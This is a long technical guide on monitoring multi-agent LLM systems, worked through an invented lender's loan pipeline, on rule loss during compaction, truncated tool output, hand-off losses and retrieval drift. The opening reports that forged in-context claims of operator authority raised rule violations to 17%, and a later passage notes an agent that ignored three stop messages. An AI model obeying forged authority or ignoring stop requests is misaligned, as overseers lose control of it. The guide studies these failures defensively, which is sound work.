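Pinning can still fail when text in the agent's recent context falsely claims the operator's authority to withdraw a rule. Such a claim raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%. Adding a statement that conversation cannot override the pinned rules reduced it only to 10%. As long as operators can change rules only through text in the context, a model cannot reliably distinguish a real change from a forged one. Chen regards a separate, trusted channel for these changes as the main open problem. Pinning also cannot protect expectations that nobody wrote down, because it needs a rule to quote.

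The simplest way to protect the lender's standing rules is to put them in the system message and confirm that the harness keeps that message. Instructions that arrive during a run, such as a loan officer's note on one file asking the agents not to count overtime pay until the employer confirms it, need a different protection. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy lasting instructions into a registry, which the harness appended to each summary. The registry kept 90–95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers per question, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

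Another approach is to keep the old text available. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced an experimental feature of Codex, the company's programming agent, in which the model keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows. This helps with details that the agent knows it needs, but an agent that has lost the bankruptcy rule may have no reason to search for it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could read, task scores were no better than with an ordinary summary.

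### When the rule is still in the window

A model can also make poor use of text that is still in its context. This problem needs a different remedy from deletion, because a larger context window prevents deletion but gives the model more text in which to overlook a rule.

The effect of length varies greatly between models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The average score was 24.3% lower over the full range than over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5% and the weakest model's by 60.5%. The largest declines were in finding passages and answering questions about them. Deleted text caused part of the average decline, because the test cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window.

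Newer models are much better at finding passages in long inputs. On a test of this skill with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining scattered evidence remains harder. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses long, fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, at 43.9%. That score reflects the difficulty of the reasoning as well as the length of the records.

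The lender's largest certified files, at 120,000 tokens, are long enough that some models perform worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models, including several older open ones, on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, partly because the models more often invented answers about things not in the documents.

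Shortening the context to avoid this can make performance worse. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%, or by half when the harness also compressed the context. Padding the context with extra text did not measurably change the rate of decline, which suggests that the number of dependent steps is the main cause.

Models also break rules that they can still recite. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing instruction and tested them over up to 12 turns of conversation. At each test, they made two copies of the conversation, then asked the model to restate the instruction in one and gave it a task to which the instruction applied in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model restated the instruction correctly but did not follow it. The share was still 84.4% without Gemini-3.1-Pro,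 by far the weakest model. A monitor that only checked whether agents could recite their rules would have missed most of these failures.

### Checks for the bankruptcy rule

Suppose the lender's rule LR-4 reads, "A bankruptcy in the past six years disqualifies the applicant. Recommend refusal and cite the document." The analysis agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the harness compacts its history at 180,000. The instructions and rules take 10,000 tokens, and each document adds 3,000. A file of 40 documents reaches 130,000 tokens, so compaction never occurred in the tests. In the file of 90 documents, it occurs after document 57, and the court notice is document 73. Under its current limits, the lender sends this file to a loan officer at the start. The lender needs four checks before it lets the agents handle such files.

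The harness should first log every compaction, with the agent's name, the number of tokens before and after, the summary, and the model and prompt that produced it. Chen's swap of summarisers is a good reason to list that model and prompt in the manifest too. The AWS guide describes a setting, off by default, that pauses the run once the summary is ready, so the harness can run the other checks. It also warns that custom instructions for the summary completely replace the default prompt. A lender that wrote only "keep the lending rules" would lose the default prompt's request to record the rest of the work.

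The second check compares hashes. The lender stores each required rule as a block of text between fixed markers, along with its certified hash. Before and after each compaction, a program outside the agents extracts the block from the text the harness is about to send and hashes it. A summary that paraphrases LR-4 will fail this check even if the meaning is intact, so the harness should then insert the stored text and check again. A match proves that the exact rule is present, but another sentence in the summary could still contradict the rule, such as a remark that all eligibility checks are complete.

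The third check probes the agent's behaviour. Following Zhu and Yuan's method, the harness copies the new context and asks the copy which findings disqualify an applicant. It gives a second copy an invented court notice and asks for a recommendation. It uses copies, which it then discards, because asking in the real run would remind the agent of the rule and change what the probe is meant to measure. The report agent needs its own probes because it has its own context. Passing one probe is weak evidence. An agent that breaks a rule 13% of the time, the rate in the rebuilt inbox after the reminder, would pass a single probe 87% of the time and all of three independent probes 66% of the time.

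For this reason, the last check does not depend on the agent's context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) argues for this approach with robot arms, where a safety rule stated at the start may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the arm nears an obstacle. Its software keeps the obstacle's position outside the conversation and verifies each route before the arm moves. For the lender, a program looks up the applicant in the court register before any report goes out. If the register shows a bankruptcy in the past six years and the report recommends approval, the program holds the report.

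For the 90-document file, the log might look like this, with invented values:

| Point in the run | Log entry | Response |
|---|---|---|
| After document 57 | Compaction of the analysis agent's history from 181,000 tokens to 4,000 | Pause the agent |
| First hash check | LR-4 missing from the new context | Insert the stored text |
| Second hash check | Hash matches the certified one | Run the probes |
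| Probes on copies | Agent states LR-4 and recommends refusal on the invented notice | Resume at document 58 |
| Before release | Register shows a bankruptcy; report recommends approval | Hold the report; a loan officer reads the file |

To hold a report, the harness must block the tool call that would send it. A message asking the agent to stop is just another instruction in the context, which the agent can ignore. Yue's agent ignored three such messages. If the lender discovers late that a rule is missing, for example because a compaction wasn't logged, it should discard everything the agent concluded since the last matching hash and restart from that point.

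Some rules, such as an instruction to treat irregular income with caution, are too vague for a program to apply to a finished report. For these, the lender has only the hash and the probes, and should send any file that fails either one to a loan officer.

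## Checking that nothing is dropped when data volumes change

Even if an analysis agent still has every lending rule, it can apply them only to the documents it receives. If a fixed limit cuts off the intake agent's list at document 60, the analysis agent won't receive the court notice in document 73.

### Limits that stay fixed while files grow

A harness usually limits the length of a tool result, the number of steps an agent may take and the time a tool may run. The context window is a further limit. If a file needs a fixed amount *a* of some resource plus an amount *b* for each document, it reaches a limit *L* at (*L* − *a*)/*b* documents. With invented values, the lender's limits look like this:

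| Limit | Growth | At 40 documents | At 90 documents | Limit reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document listing, cut at 6,000 characters | 100 characters per document | 4,000 | 9,000 | 60 documents |
| Tool calls, at most 60 per file | 10, plus 1 per document | 50 | 100 | 50 documents |
| Search tool, stops after 120 seconds | 2 seconds per document | 80 | 180 | 60 documents |
| Report agent's window, 32,000 tokens | 5,000, plus 600 per document | 29,000 | 59,000 | 45 documents |

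No test file reached any of these limits, but a file of 61 documents exceeds all four. The lender could have made the table before release by measuring how each quantity grew across its 300 test files.

The last row also depends on the number of agents, because three earlier agents each add 200 tokens per document to what the report agent reads. A fourth would raise the total to 800 tokens per document and fill the window at 33 documents, which is within the certified range.

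*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system of six agents that assess a company's security risks. Each agent writes its results into a shared context that the others read. With a context window of 128,000 tokens, the system finished an assessment in under 15 minutes. On a smaller graphics card with a window of 4,096 tokens, it completed none of 30 attempts, because the shared context outgrew the window by the third or fourth agent. Single-agent runs all finished on the same card.

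The 4,096-token window was a default of the serving software, Ollama, not a property of the card. Ollama's *Context length* documentation gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, 32,000 for cards with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. It recommends at least 64,000 for agents. Defaults also differ between engines on the same machine. Docker's *Configuration options* lists 4,096 tokens for one engine and the model's maximum for another. Moving a system to another machine can therefore shrink its window even if nobody changes a setting.

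The security system failed to finish, so nobody acted on its output, but an overflow can also go unnoticed. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a page from a programming course, Ollama drops the oldest messages until the prompt fits and records this only in its debug log. Operators who run their own models should check at start-up that the context window allocated by the running server matches the certified value.

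### Tool results cut before the model reads them

A large context window does not help if the harness cuts text before it reaches the model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel traces, which are detailed logs of the operating system's activity. Across 720 runs, the largest prompt filled 5.75% of a 400,000-token window, but the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%) because it kept only the beginning of any long result. The results were in JSON, a text format in which every bracket must close, and programs could no longer parse any of the shortened results.

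Which fields were lost depended on their position, and the tool always wrote them in the same order, so the cut always removed the same ones. In 742 calls with cut results, one list of containers (isolated packages in which programs run) reached the model 4.7% of the time, while another list did so 99.3% of the time. The list that rarely reached the model was the only one that showed faults in containers already running when the trace began. The agent named the right container in 0 to 24 of 60 runs for such faults, compared with 40 to 55 of 60 for faults that started a new process. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces.

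The lender can test for such a cut without a model. Sehgal and colleagues reran the same rule on 864 recorded results, and every result over the limit broke. None broke under a revised rule that removed only whole records. Results from tools that list things broke most often: half of the process listings broke, compared with 1% of short summaries. One result from a production system with 21 containers was 33,370 characters long, and the limit was 6,000. The cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the result's first list and none of the 128 in its second. The lender should therefore start with the tool that lists an applicant's documents.

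Other software cuts results in similar ways. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks. One of them, langchain-core, had a function that keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and another, smolagents, deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three did not cut tool output at all, so long output can overflow the context window instead. In the whole survey, they found only one component that cuts by whole lines and reports the cut.

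A log of what the model received cannot show what was cut, because it contains only the shortened text. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test of whether a lower limit on tool output changes a programming agent's costs. The traces kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether the 30,000-byte limit had ever taken effect. A harness should log the length of every result before and after cutting.

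### Whether the cut changed the answers

The field data cannot show that the cut caused the wrong diagnoses, partly because the release that fixed it also added two analysis tools. Sehgal and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, reintroducing the defects one at a time while keeping the agent, model, tools and task fixed. The table shows results for faults that started a new process, with medians in every column except the first. The last column is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran.

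| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired harness | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Cut restored | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut restored, field order reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Field order reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the field order would remove the culprit from the listings and make the agent less accurate. The culprit did disappear from every listing, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, so it also appeared in the first rows of other tables, and those rows were not cut. The agent could identify it from those tables, but doing so took up to 43% more tool calls.

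Sehgal and colleagues then examined a production trace in which the fault was less obvious. The agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut. This is weak evidence that the cut reduces accuracy, because even if it made no difference, all three correct answers would fall among the repaired runs 12% of the time. They leave the effect on accuracy open, and their results come from one harness and one model.

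A separate experiment supports the idea of a second route. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues planted a wrong result in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline that solved mathematics problems. With their main model, the pipeline kept 37% of its normal accuracy when later stages received only the previous stage's output, and 69% when they also received the original problem. Replacing the problem's text with blanks reduced the figure to 22%, so the benefit came from the content and not from the longer prompt.

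If a document is missing, the agents can still find some of the lender's facts in other documents. Late payments might appear in bank statements, the credit report and reminder letters, but the bankruptcy might appear only in document 73. The experiment also suggests that a rise in tool calls for files of the same size is an early warning sign, because the agents may be working around missing data while their recommendations are still correct.

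### Losses over several hand-offs

A file goes through five hand-offs from the document store, through the four agents, to the loan officer. If each hand-off keeps 98% of the documents, about 90% (0.98^5) reach the loan officer, or 81 of 90. The chance that all 90 arrive is 0.98^450, or about one in 9,000. To keep 99% of the documents over all five hand-offs, each one would have to keep 99.8%.

This calculation assumes that every hand-off loses records at random and at the same rate. If each hand-off instead keeps at most 60 documents, the first removes a third of the file and the second removes nothing more.

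A table in Dexing Liu's *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests much heavier losses, but its figures for five and ten hand-offs are not a sound basis for estimating the lender's losses. The table shows "data consistency" falling from 100% at one hand-off to 51.8% at five and 23.5% at ten. The paper does not describe an experiment at those depths or name a model. Its relay tests cover three scenarios without giving the number of hand-offs, and 86–96% of the information survived in the largest of them. Liu's companion paper, *Channel Fracture* (2026), reports 87–94% from ten runs per scenario. Both papers also promote Liu's own protocol, which scored 100%.

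*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) gives a better-documented measurement. Each message contained twelve known facts, which six agents in turn had to pass on. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format, and in most formats the loss occurred when the first agent rewrote the message. With a small model (1.5 billion parameters), 61% to 82% survived. Losses therefore depend on the model as well as the number of hand-offs. Given a plain instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, the strong model preserved all the facts, in shorter messages than JSON needed.

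Zeng's agents only had to repeat what they received, whereas the lender's agents select and condense. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much condensing can reduce accuracy on mathematics problems, using 21 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. One model solved 15.0% of the problems in four stages when each stage saw only the previous stage's output, 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call. In a three-stage version with the same model, changing a hand-off instruction reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The changed instruction told the stage that listed the quantities to also keep "every relationship stated between them".

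If only one stage can see the original again, it should be the one after the hand-off that loses information. On one of the two benchmarks, all seven models did slightly worse when the stage before the loss saw the original again than when no stage did. In the loan system, the analysis agent condenses the most, so the report agent most needs access to the original documents.

Repeated summarising also loses information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), Yibo Liu had chains of eight agents play games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight rounds, a chain had learned about as much as a single agent with its full history learned in four. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. In the games with the largest losses, letting the writer consult the records of all earlier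 rounds recovered 70–82% of the loss in the stronger models, with notes of the same length. An agent in the loan system should therefore write its hand-off from the stored documents, not from the previous agent's summary.

### Counting records from the file to the report

A control total is a count taken before and after each stage of processing. The number of records a stage receives should equal the number it passes on plus the number it sets aside for a stated reason. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark papers, accounts for its sources this way. It sent 173,032 records to abstract screening, excluded 131,525 and held back 25,079 as uncertain, which left 16,428. Of these, 52 were unavailable, 1,424 failed the final check and 185 remained unresolved, leaving 14,767 for the analysis. The sums match, so no record disappeared without an explanation.

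For the lender's 90-document file, the control totals might look like this, with invented values:

| Hand-off | Documents in | Passed on | Set aside, with reason | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store to intake agent | 90 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Intake agent to retrieval agent | 60 | 58 | 2 (duplicates) | 0 |
| Retrieval agent to analysis agent | 58 | 41 | 17 (no match in any search) | 0 |
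| Analysis agent to report agent | 41 | 9 | 32 (no bearing on a rule) | 0 |

Only the first row shows the loss. Every later stage accounts for everything it received, so a lender that began counting at the intake agent's list would find nothing wrong. An ordinary program therefore has to take the first count from the document store, as in the size check at intake.

The program should also check that records arrive, not only that they were sent. *Channel Fracture* describes a scheduled job meant to store a fact in another agent's memory. The job finished and the sender's checks passed, but the other agent's memory stayed empty because the scheduler had disabled the memory tools.

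Comparing document numbers as well as totals shows which documents are missing, here 61 to 90. It also catches omissions when a model invents as many entries as it leaves out, which keeps the total correct. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1, by now an old model, had to sort lists of American presidents. In 42 of 200 trials, it left out at least one name that was in the prompt. It omitted no names from lists of up to ten, but it omitted names in more than half of the trials with 25 or 30. On the longest lists, it mostly added presidents who were not in the prompt.

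Asking a second model to look for gaps is a poor substitute for counting. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models could find the missing members of incomplete lists. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found 10–15% of them. A 72-billion-parameter model found 37.5%, but it also added more than five wrong items per list when nothing was missing.

Before any agent reads a tool result, a program should also try to parse the text that the harness is about to deliver. This check would have flagged all 3,827 cut results in the kernel-trace study. It works only at that point, because a language model can read broken JSON and write a valid list of the 60 documents it saw. The check misses a cut that falls between two records and leaves the format intact, so the listing tool should state the total number of documents at the start of its result, where a cut at the end cannot remove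 it. The program can then compare that total with the number of records that follow.

Raising the limit only moves the problem to larger files. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes capping the length of every result the model sees while keeping the full output available. The harness could save the complete listing to a file and send the agent a preview with the file's location, but the agent might never open the file. In the loan system, it would be safer for a program to give the intake agent the listing in pages of 20 documents and tick off each document.

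### Runs that stop at a limit

Agents can also leave documents unread because they run out of steps. In a separate set of runs, Sehgal and colleagues found that 51% of 554 workers (agents that each investigate part of a fault) stopped at exactly the step limit. Workers also did not have to report, and 98 of them sent no report. The agent that wrote the verdict could not tell a worker that had found nothing from one that had not reported.

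A run that was cut short may produce a result that looks complete. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that searches stored records for up to 20 rounds. If it runs out of rounds, it assembles its answer the same way it does when it judges the evidence sufficient. The agent ran out of rounds in up to 4.7% of queries, depending on the benchmark. At that rate, up to 470 of the lender's files each month would look finished when they were not.

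The remedy is to record why each run ended. Joshi requires every run to have exactly one recorded end reason and every tool call to have exactly one result. Harnesses often break such rules. Joshi's own harness failed 14 of the 30 items on his checklist. In one case, it reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several agents, labels sub-agents that submit nothing and keeps this label separate from the score.

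Recording why each run ended can also reveal that a limit is too tight for ordinary work. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) did this and found that 7 of 10 runs with the full context stopped at the 24-turn limit. The time pressure therefore existed without compression, although compression reduced how much the agent finished within the limit.

The lender should calculate the share of runs that reach a limit separately for each agent and range of file sizes. If 400 of its 10,000 monthly files have more than 50 documents, and every run on those files reaches the limit of 60 tool calls, the overall share is still only 4%. Each agent should also have to submit a list of the documents it examined, even when it found nothing in them, so that the harness can treat a missing list as an error.

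### Detecting a shift in file sizes

The size check at intake already sends each file of more than 40 documents to a loan officer. A test on the whole stream of files can show the lender earlier that its applicants are changing. The usual test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two samples in the share of files at or below any given size. For 300 test files and 10,000 live files, a gap of more than about 0.08 is significant at the 5% level.

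This test would probably miss the lender's problem. Suppose that 5% of live files have more than 40 documents and the rest resemble the test files, none of which has more than 40. The expected gap is then 0.05, which is too small to raise an alarm. The test responds to changes in the bulk of the files, but fixed limits affect only the largest ones.

Counting the live files that are larger than the largest test file is simpler and more sensitive. If the test files had come from the same mix as the live ones, the chance that none of the 300 exceeded 40 documents would be 0.95^300, or about one in five million. The lender can track the size of the largest 1% of files each week and raise an alert when it comes within a few documents of the lowest limit, to get a warning before files exceed it.

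Entry length needs to be tracked as well as the number of documents. The listing reaches its limit at 60 documents when each entry takes up 100 characters. If a new upload form produced longer file names and each entry grew to 150 characters, the listing would reach its limit at 40 documents, and a monitor that tracked only the document count would not detect the change. Whether such growth also requires a new approval is a separate decision.

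### What a count cannot catch

A record can arrive and still end up in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a flat list of records and asked them to convert it to nested JSON, for example by school, class and student. With 48 records, one 12-billion-parameter model kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the correct place. Whole records usually moved together, so a student's name and grade stayed paired under the wrong class. With 16 records, the models correctly placed nearly every value they kept, and the gap appeared as the lists grew. A larger model of the same family placed 99.9% correctly. Putting the input in the same order as the output and writing each record with its full path gave three smaller models a perfect score on the new test cases.

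In the loan system, such an error could attach a co-applicant's debt to the applicant. All 90 documents would still be present and the JSON would still be valid. To catch the error, a program has to check each important value along with the person and document it belongs to. For example, if the report lists the applicant's debt as 40,000 euros and cites document 31, the program can look up both the amount and the name in that document.

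Models can also misread complete data, and the risk is higher for long tool results, as it is for other long inputs. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), accuracy generally fell as complete results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Once an error is in a message, later agents tend to preserve it. When Zeng replaced one person's name with another halfway along a chain, the wrong name survived three more hand-offs in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. The lender's control totals would not detect an error like this, because they would still balance at each hand-off.

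## Checking that retrieval still returns the right documents

In the control totals for the 90-document file, the retrieval agent set aside 17 documents because they matched none of its searches. Even if the lender repaired the truncated list, the court notice could end up in that group and the sums would still balance, because the sums don't show whether a search found the documents that matter.

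The lender's agents search two collections, the applicant's file and the lending manual. The file is different for each applicant. The manual's detailed rules are too long for the system message and change a few times a year.

### How a search picks its passages

Before any agent asks a question, retrieval software splits each document into passages. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes a company system that uses 512-token passages, with 64 tokens of overlap between neighbours. A split can separate a rule from its exception. When passages have a fixed length, adding a paragraph near the top of a document also moves every later boundary, which may split a rule that nobody edited.

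An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in that system) arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The same model converts the query. The software usually measures the similarity of a query *q* and a passage *d* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (*q* · *d*)/(|*q*||*d*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so changing the model normally means converting the whole collection again. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) offers a shortcut that translates new queries into the old model's vectors and keeps 95–99% of the search quality of a full conversion. Even a full conversion changes which documents the search returns. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) compared three embedding models on 100 queries, and any two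 models agreed on only 43–54% of the top 50 documents.

Comparing a query with every vector in a large collection takes too long, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the most promising part of the index. Some indexes group the vectors into clusters and search the nearest clusters, while others link each vector to its neighbours and follow the links towards the query. Engineers tune these indexes to a target average recall, where recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search finds. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average of 99% and found that 5–19% of ordinary queries fell below that level. After five rounds of inserting and deleting 10% of the data, the share for one index rose from 13.5% to 22.3%. Deletions can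 also leave entries that no link reaches, so operators commonly rebuild link-based indexes after a certain number of deletions, according to *SHINE* (2025). The lender can avoid the problem for applicants' files by using exact search, because a file of 90 documents yields only about 600 passages.

Many systems add a keyword search and have a second model rescore the best candidates. They may also remove passages that the agent has no permission to read. If an administrator withdrew the retrieval agent's access to court documents, the search could return 20 other passages without reporting an error.

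The last step keeps only the top *k* results, 20 in the lender's case, so a tiny difference in score can leave a passage out. Suppose the passages ranked 20th and 21st score 0.7312 and 0.7311. In Wang and Tallent's tests, storing the vectors with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers moved them by about 0.0006, which could be enough to swap the two passages.

The agents also word their queries differently from run to run. *"Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?"* (2026) tested retrieval from manuals for a large industrial system. The right procedure was among the first four results for only 19% of questions that used synonyms or different verbs, less than half the rate for accurately worded questions. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), spelling errors cut one model's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. An agent that searches for "insolvency" in one run and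 "bankruptcy" in the next may therefore see different documents.

### Repeated searches and growing collections

When Wang and Tallent kept the documents, vectors and random seeds fixed, every type of index they tested returned identical lists in all five runs. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, found much more variation in a live service, Reddit Answers, which writes answers from posts on the discussion site Reddit. They sent it the same 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart. Two runs used exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6% of the time for questions from small ones. For large communities, the answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs that used the same posts, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs that used different posts, so retrieval caused almost all of the variation.

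The two studies are compatible, because Reddit's collection kept growing and outsiders cannot control the service's settings. For the lender, they suggest that different search results on unchanged documents are a sign that the configuration has changed.

Adding documents to an index changes results more predictably. Wang and Tallent added 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and found that about 80% of the earlier top 50 remained, in the same order. This is the expected share, because the old documents make up 80% of the enlarged index, and new ones that are equally relevant would take a fifth of the places. An old passage's similarity to the query stays the same, but others push it down the list, as when the court notice slipped from fifteenth place to twenty-seventh.

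The largest experiment on how growth affects answers comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. They asked 500 questions about an invented company and enlarged its document collection in 28 steps. The relevant documents and the most misleading ones were present from the start, so each step added only background material. One model read the results of every search method, and the scores reward correct and complete answers:

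| Search method | 1,144 documents | 2,254 documents | 42,587 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 74.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 50.5 |
| Vector search | 58.1 | 55.7 | 40.7 | 29.9 |
| Agent browsing the files | 77.4 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 30.7 |

The browsing agent failed mainly at finding documents. On 150 of the questions at full size, it found at least one relevant document only 39% of the time, compared with 71.6% for keyword ranking, but it answered better when it did find one. Giving the agent a keyword search raised its score on those questions from 36.9 to 69.4.

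The drops in the table come from a collection that grew about 450-fold. The lender's files have roughly doubled, and a doubling lowered the three methods' scores by two to three points. Growth can even help, as *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) found that enlarging a collection often made the top eight passages more likely to contain the answer, because the added documents contained it too. More bank statements can help confirm an applicant's salary in this way, but they only make it harder to find a bankruptcy that appears in a single notice.

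### Variation that changes the decision

Loh and Lee consider a few missed neighbours unimportant in applications where the results are interchangeable, and they count retrieval for language models among these. Many of the lender's searches do have interchangeable results. If one run finds the May payslip and another finds the June payslip, and both show the same salary, the recommendation stays the same. But missing the court notice matters, because no other document can replace it.

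To separate the two cases, the lender can run the later agents on each set of passages and compare the recommendations. Comparing the wording of the reports would be misleading, because two reports that differ only in a number would get nearly identical similarity scores. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out a similar problem in retrieval: when an amendment changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the question.

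For the same reason, a search can easily return an outdated rule. The index may be stale, meaning it lacks the current version, or it may hold both versions and rank the old one first. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) is a test built from 80 invented company policies, each with a current and a superseded document. The required document ranked first in 89.6% of tasks when the search took validity into account, and in 48.3% when it did not.

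None of the nine models Shams tested could succeed with a stale index, because success required retrieving the current document. The more useful finding is that they almost always failed to give a usable answer, which an operator can notice. The models were much less cautious when the system supplied text from the wrong session, giving a wrong answer that the retrieved text supported in 78% of those cases.

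Agents also act on revoked policies. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested memory systems that mark a policy as revoked but keep it. Two of the systems returned the revoked policy ahead of its replacement in every scenario, though one did so only after the researchers switched off its default filter. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, the agents then took the action that the current policy forbade. Telling the agents to disregard superseded facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was superseded. Filtering out revoked records during the search lowered it to zero.

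A filter needs reliable labels, so the lender should enter the version and dates of every rule itself. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as plain text and left the systems to work out which one replaced the other, the best system marked the old policy as revoked in six of nine scenarios. The labels should include the date each rule takes effect, because the newest version may not apply yet. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a small test on building regulations in which one answer in five presented a provision as current before it had come into force.

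### Several agents searching for one rule

If three agents each find a needed passage 95% of the time, and their searches are independent, all three find it in 0.95³, or about 86%, of files. Real searches are often correlated, because the agents use the same index and similar queries. The table compares independence with the opposite extreme, in which the agents always succeed or fail together, for 10,000 files:

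| Outcome | Independent searches | Fully correlated searches |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents find the passage | 8,574 | 9,500 |
| Only one or two find it | 1,425 | 0 |
| None finds it | 1 | 500 |

Correlation makes it more likely that all three agents succeed, but it also makes the failures harder to detect. A program that compares the agents' results could flag the 1,425 files on which they differ, but not the 500 files that all three get wrong.

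Shen and colleagues measured something close to the second column. Three agents with different questions searched one store, and all three retrieved the revoked policy in all 810 runs. Each agent chose the forbidden action about 44% of the time. If their choices had been independent, all three would have been wrong in about 8.5% of runs, but they were all wrong in 41.6%. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, since some scenarios misled almost every agent and others almost none. A reviewing agent that never saw the first agent's proposal still repeated its error 96.3% of the time. The lender cannot count a second agent as an independent check if both agents search the same index.

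Agents can also retrieve two versions of the same rule and combine them into one that appears in neither. Suppose version 3 of the lending manual limits monthly debt payments to 40% of gross income, and version 4, in force since 1 October, limits them to 45% of net income. An applicant earns 4,000 euros gross and 3,000 net a month, and pays 1,700 on debts. The limit is 1,600 euros under version 3 and 1,350 under version 4, so the applicant fails under both. If the retrieval agent finds the new percentage and the analysis agent finds the old definition of income, they calculate a limit of 1,800 euros, and the report wrongly recommends approval.

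Even a single search can mix old and new versions of a document if it runs during an update. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, sent about 20 searches a second to a memory system while changing one document three or four times a minute. Between 1.66% and 2.36% of searches returned old and new content from that document together. Running each search twice did not solve the problem. Two other methods prevented it in all 24,020 searches run with each. One makes searches wait until any running update finishes. The other compares a version counter before and after the search and repeats the search if the counter has changed.

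Both methods protect one search at a time. Two agents that search an hour apart can still get different versions, so the lender needs to tie the whole loan file to one version of the manual. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) adds a check just before an agent acts. When agents reread the current policy first, one action in 240 was still wrong, so the system also compares the version each proposal was based on with the version in force.

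### Five checks on the new debt rule

The lender can start with fixed test queries whose correct passages it knows. It needs at least one query for each rule in the manual, in several wordings taken from real runs. To test retrieval from applicants' files, it can insert an invented court notice into copies of old files of different sizes. The program should record the right passage's rank as well as its presence, so that the lender can notice a fall from third place to eighteenth before the passage drops out of the top 20. Repeating a query without knowing the right passage is not enough, because the same passage may be missing each time. Reddit Answers left out the post a question came from in more than half of cases, and it usually left out the same post each time.

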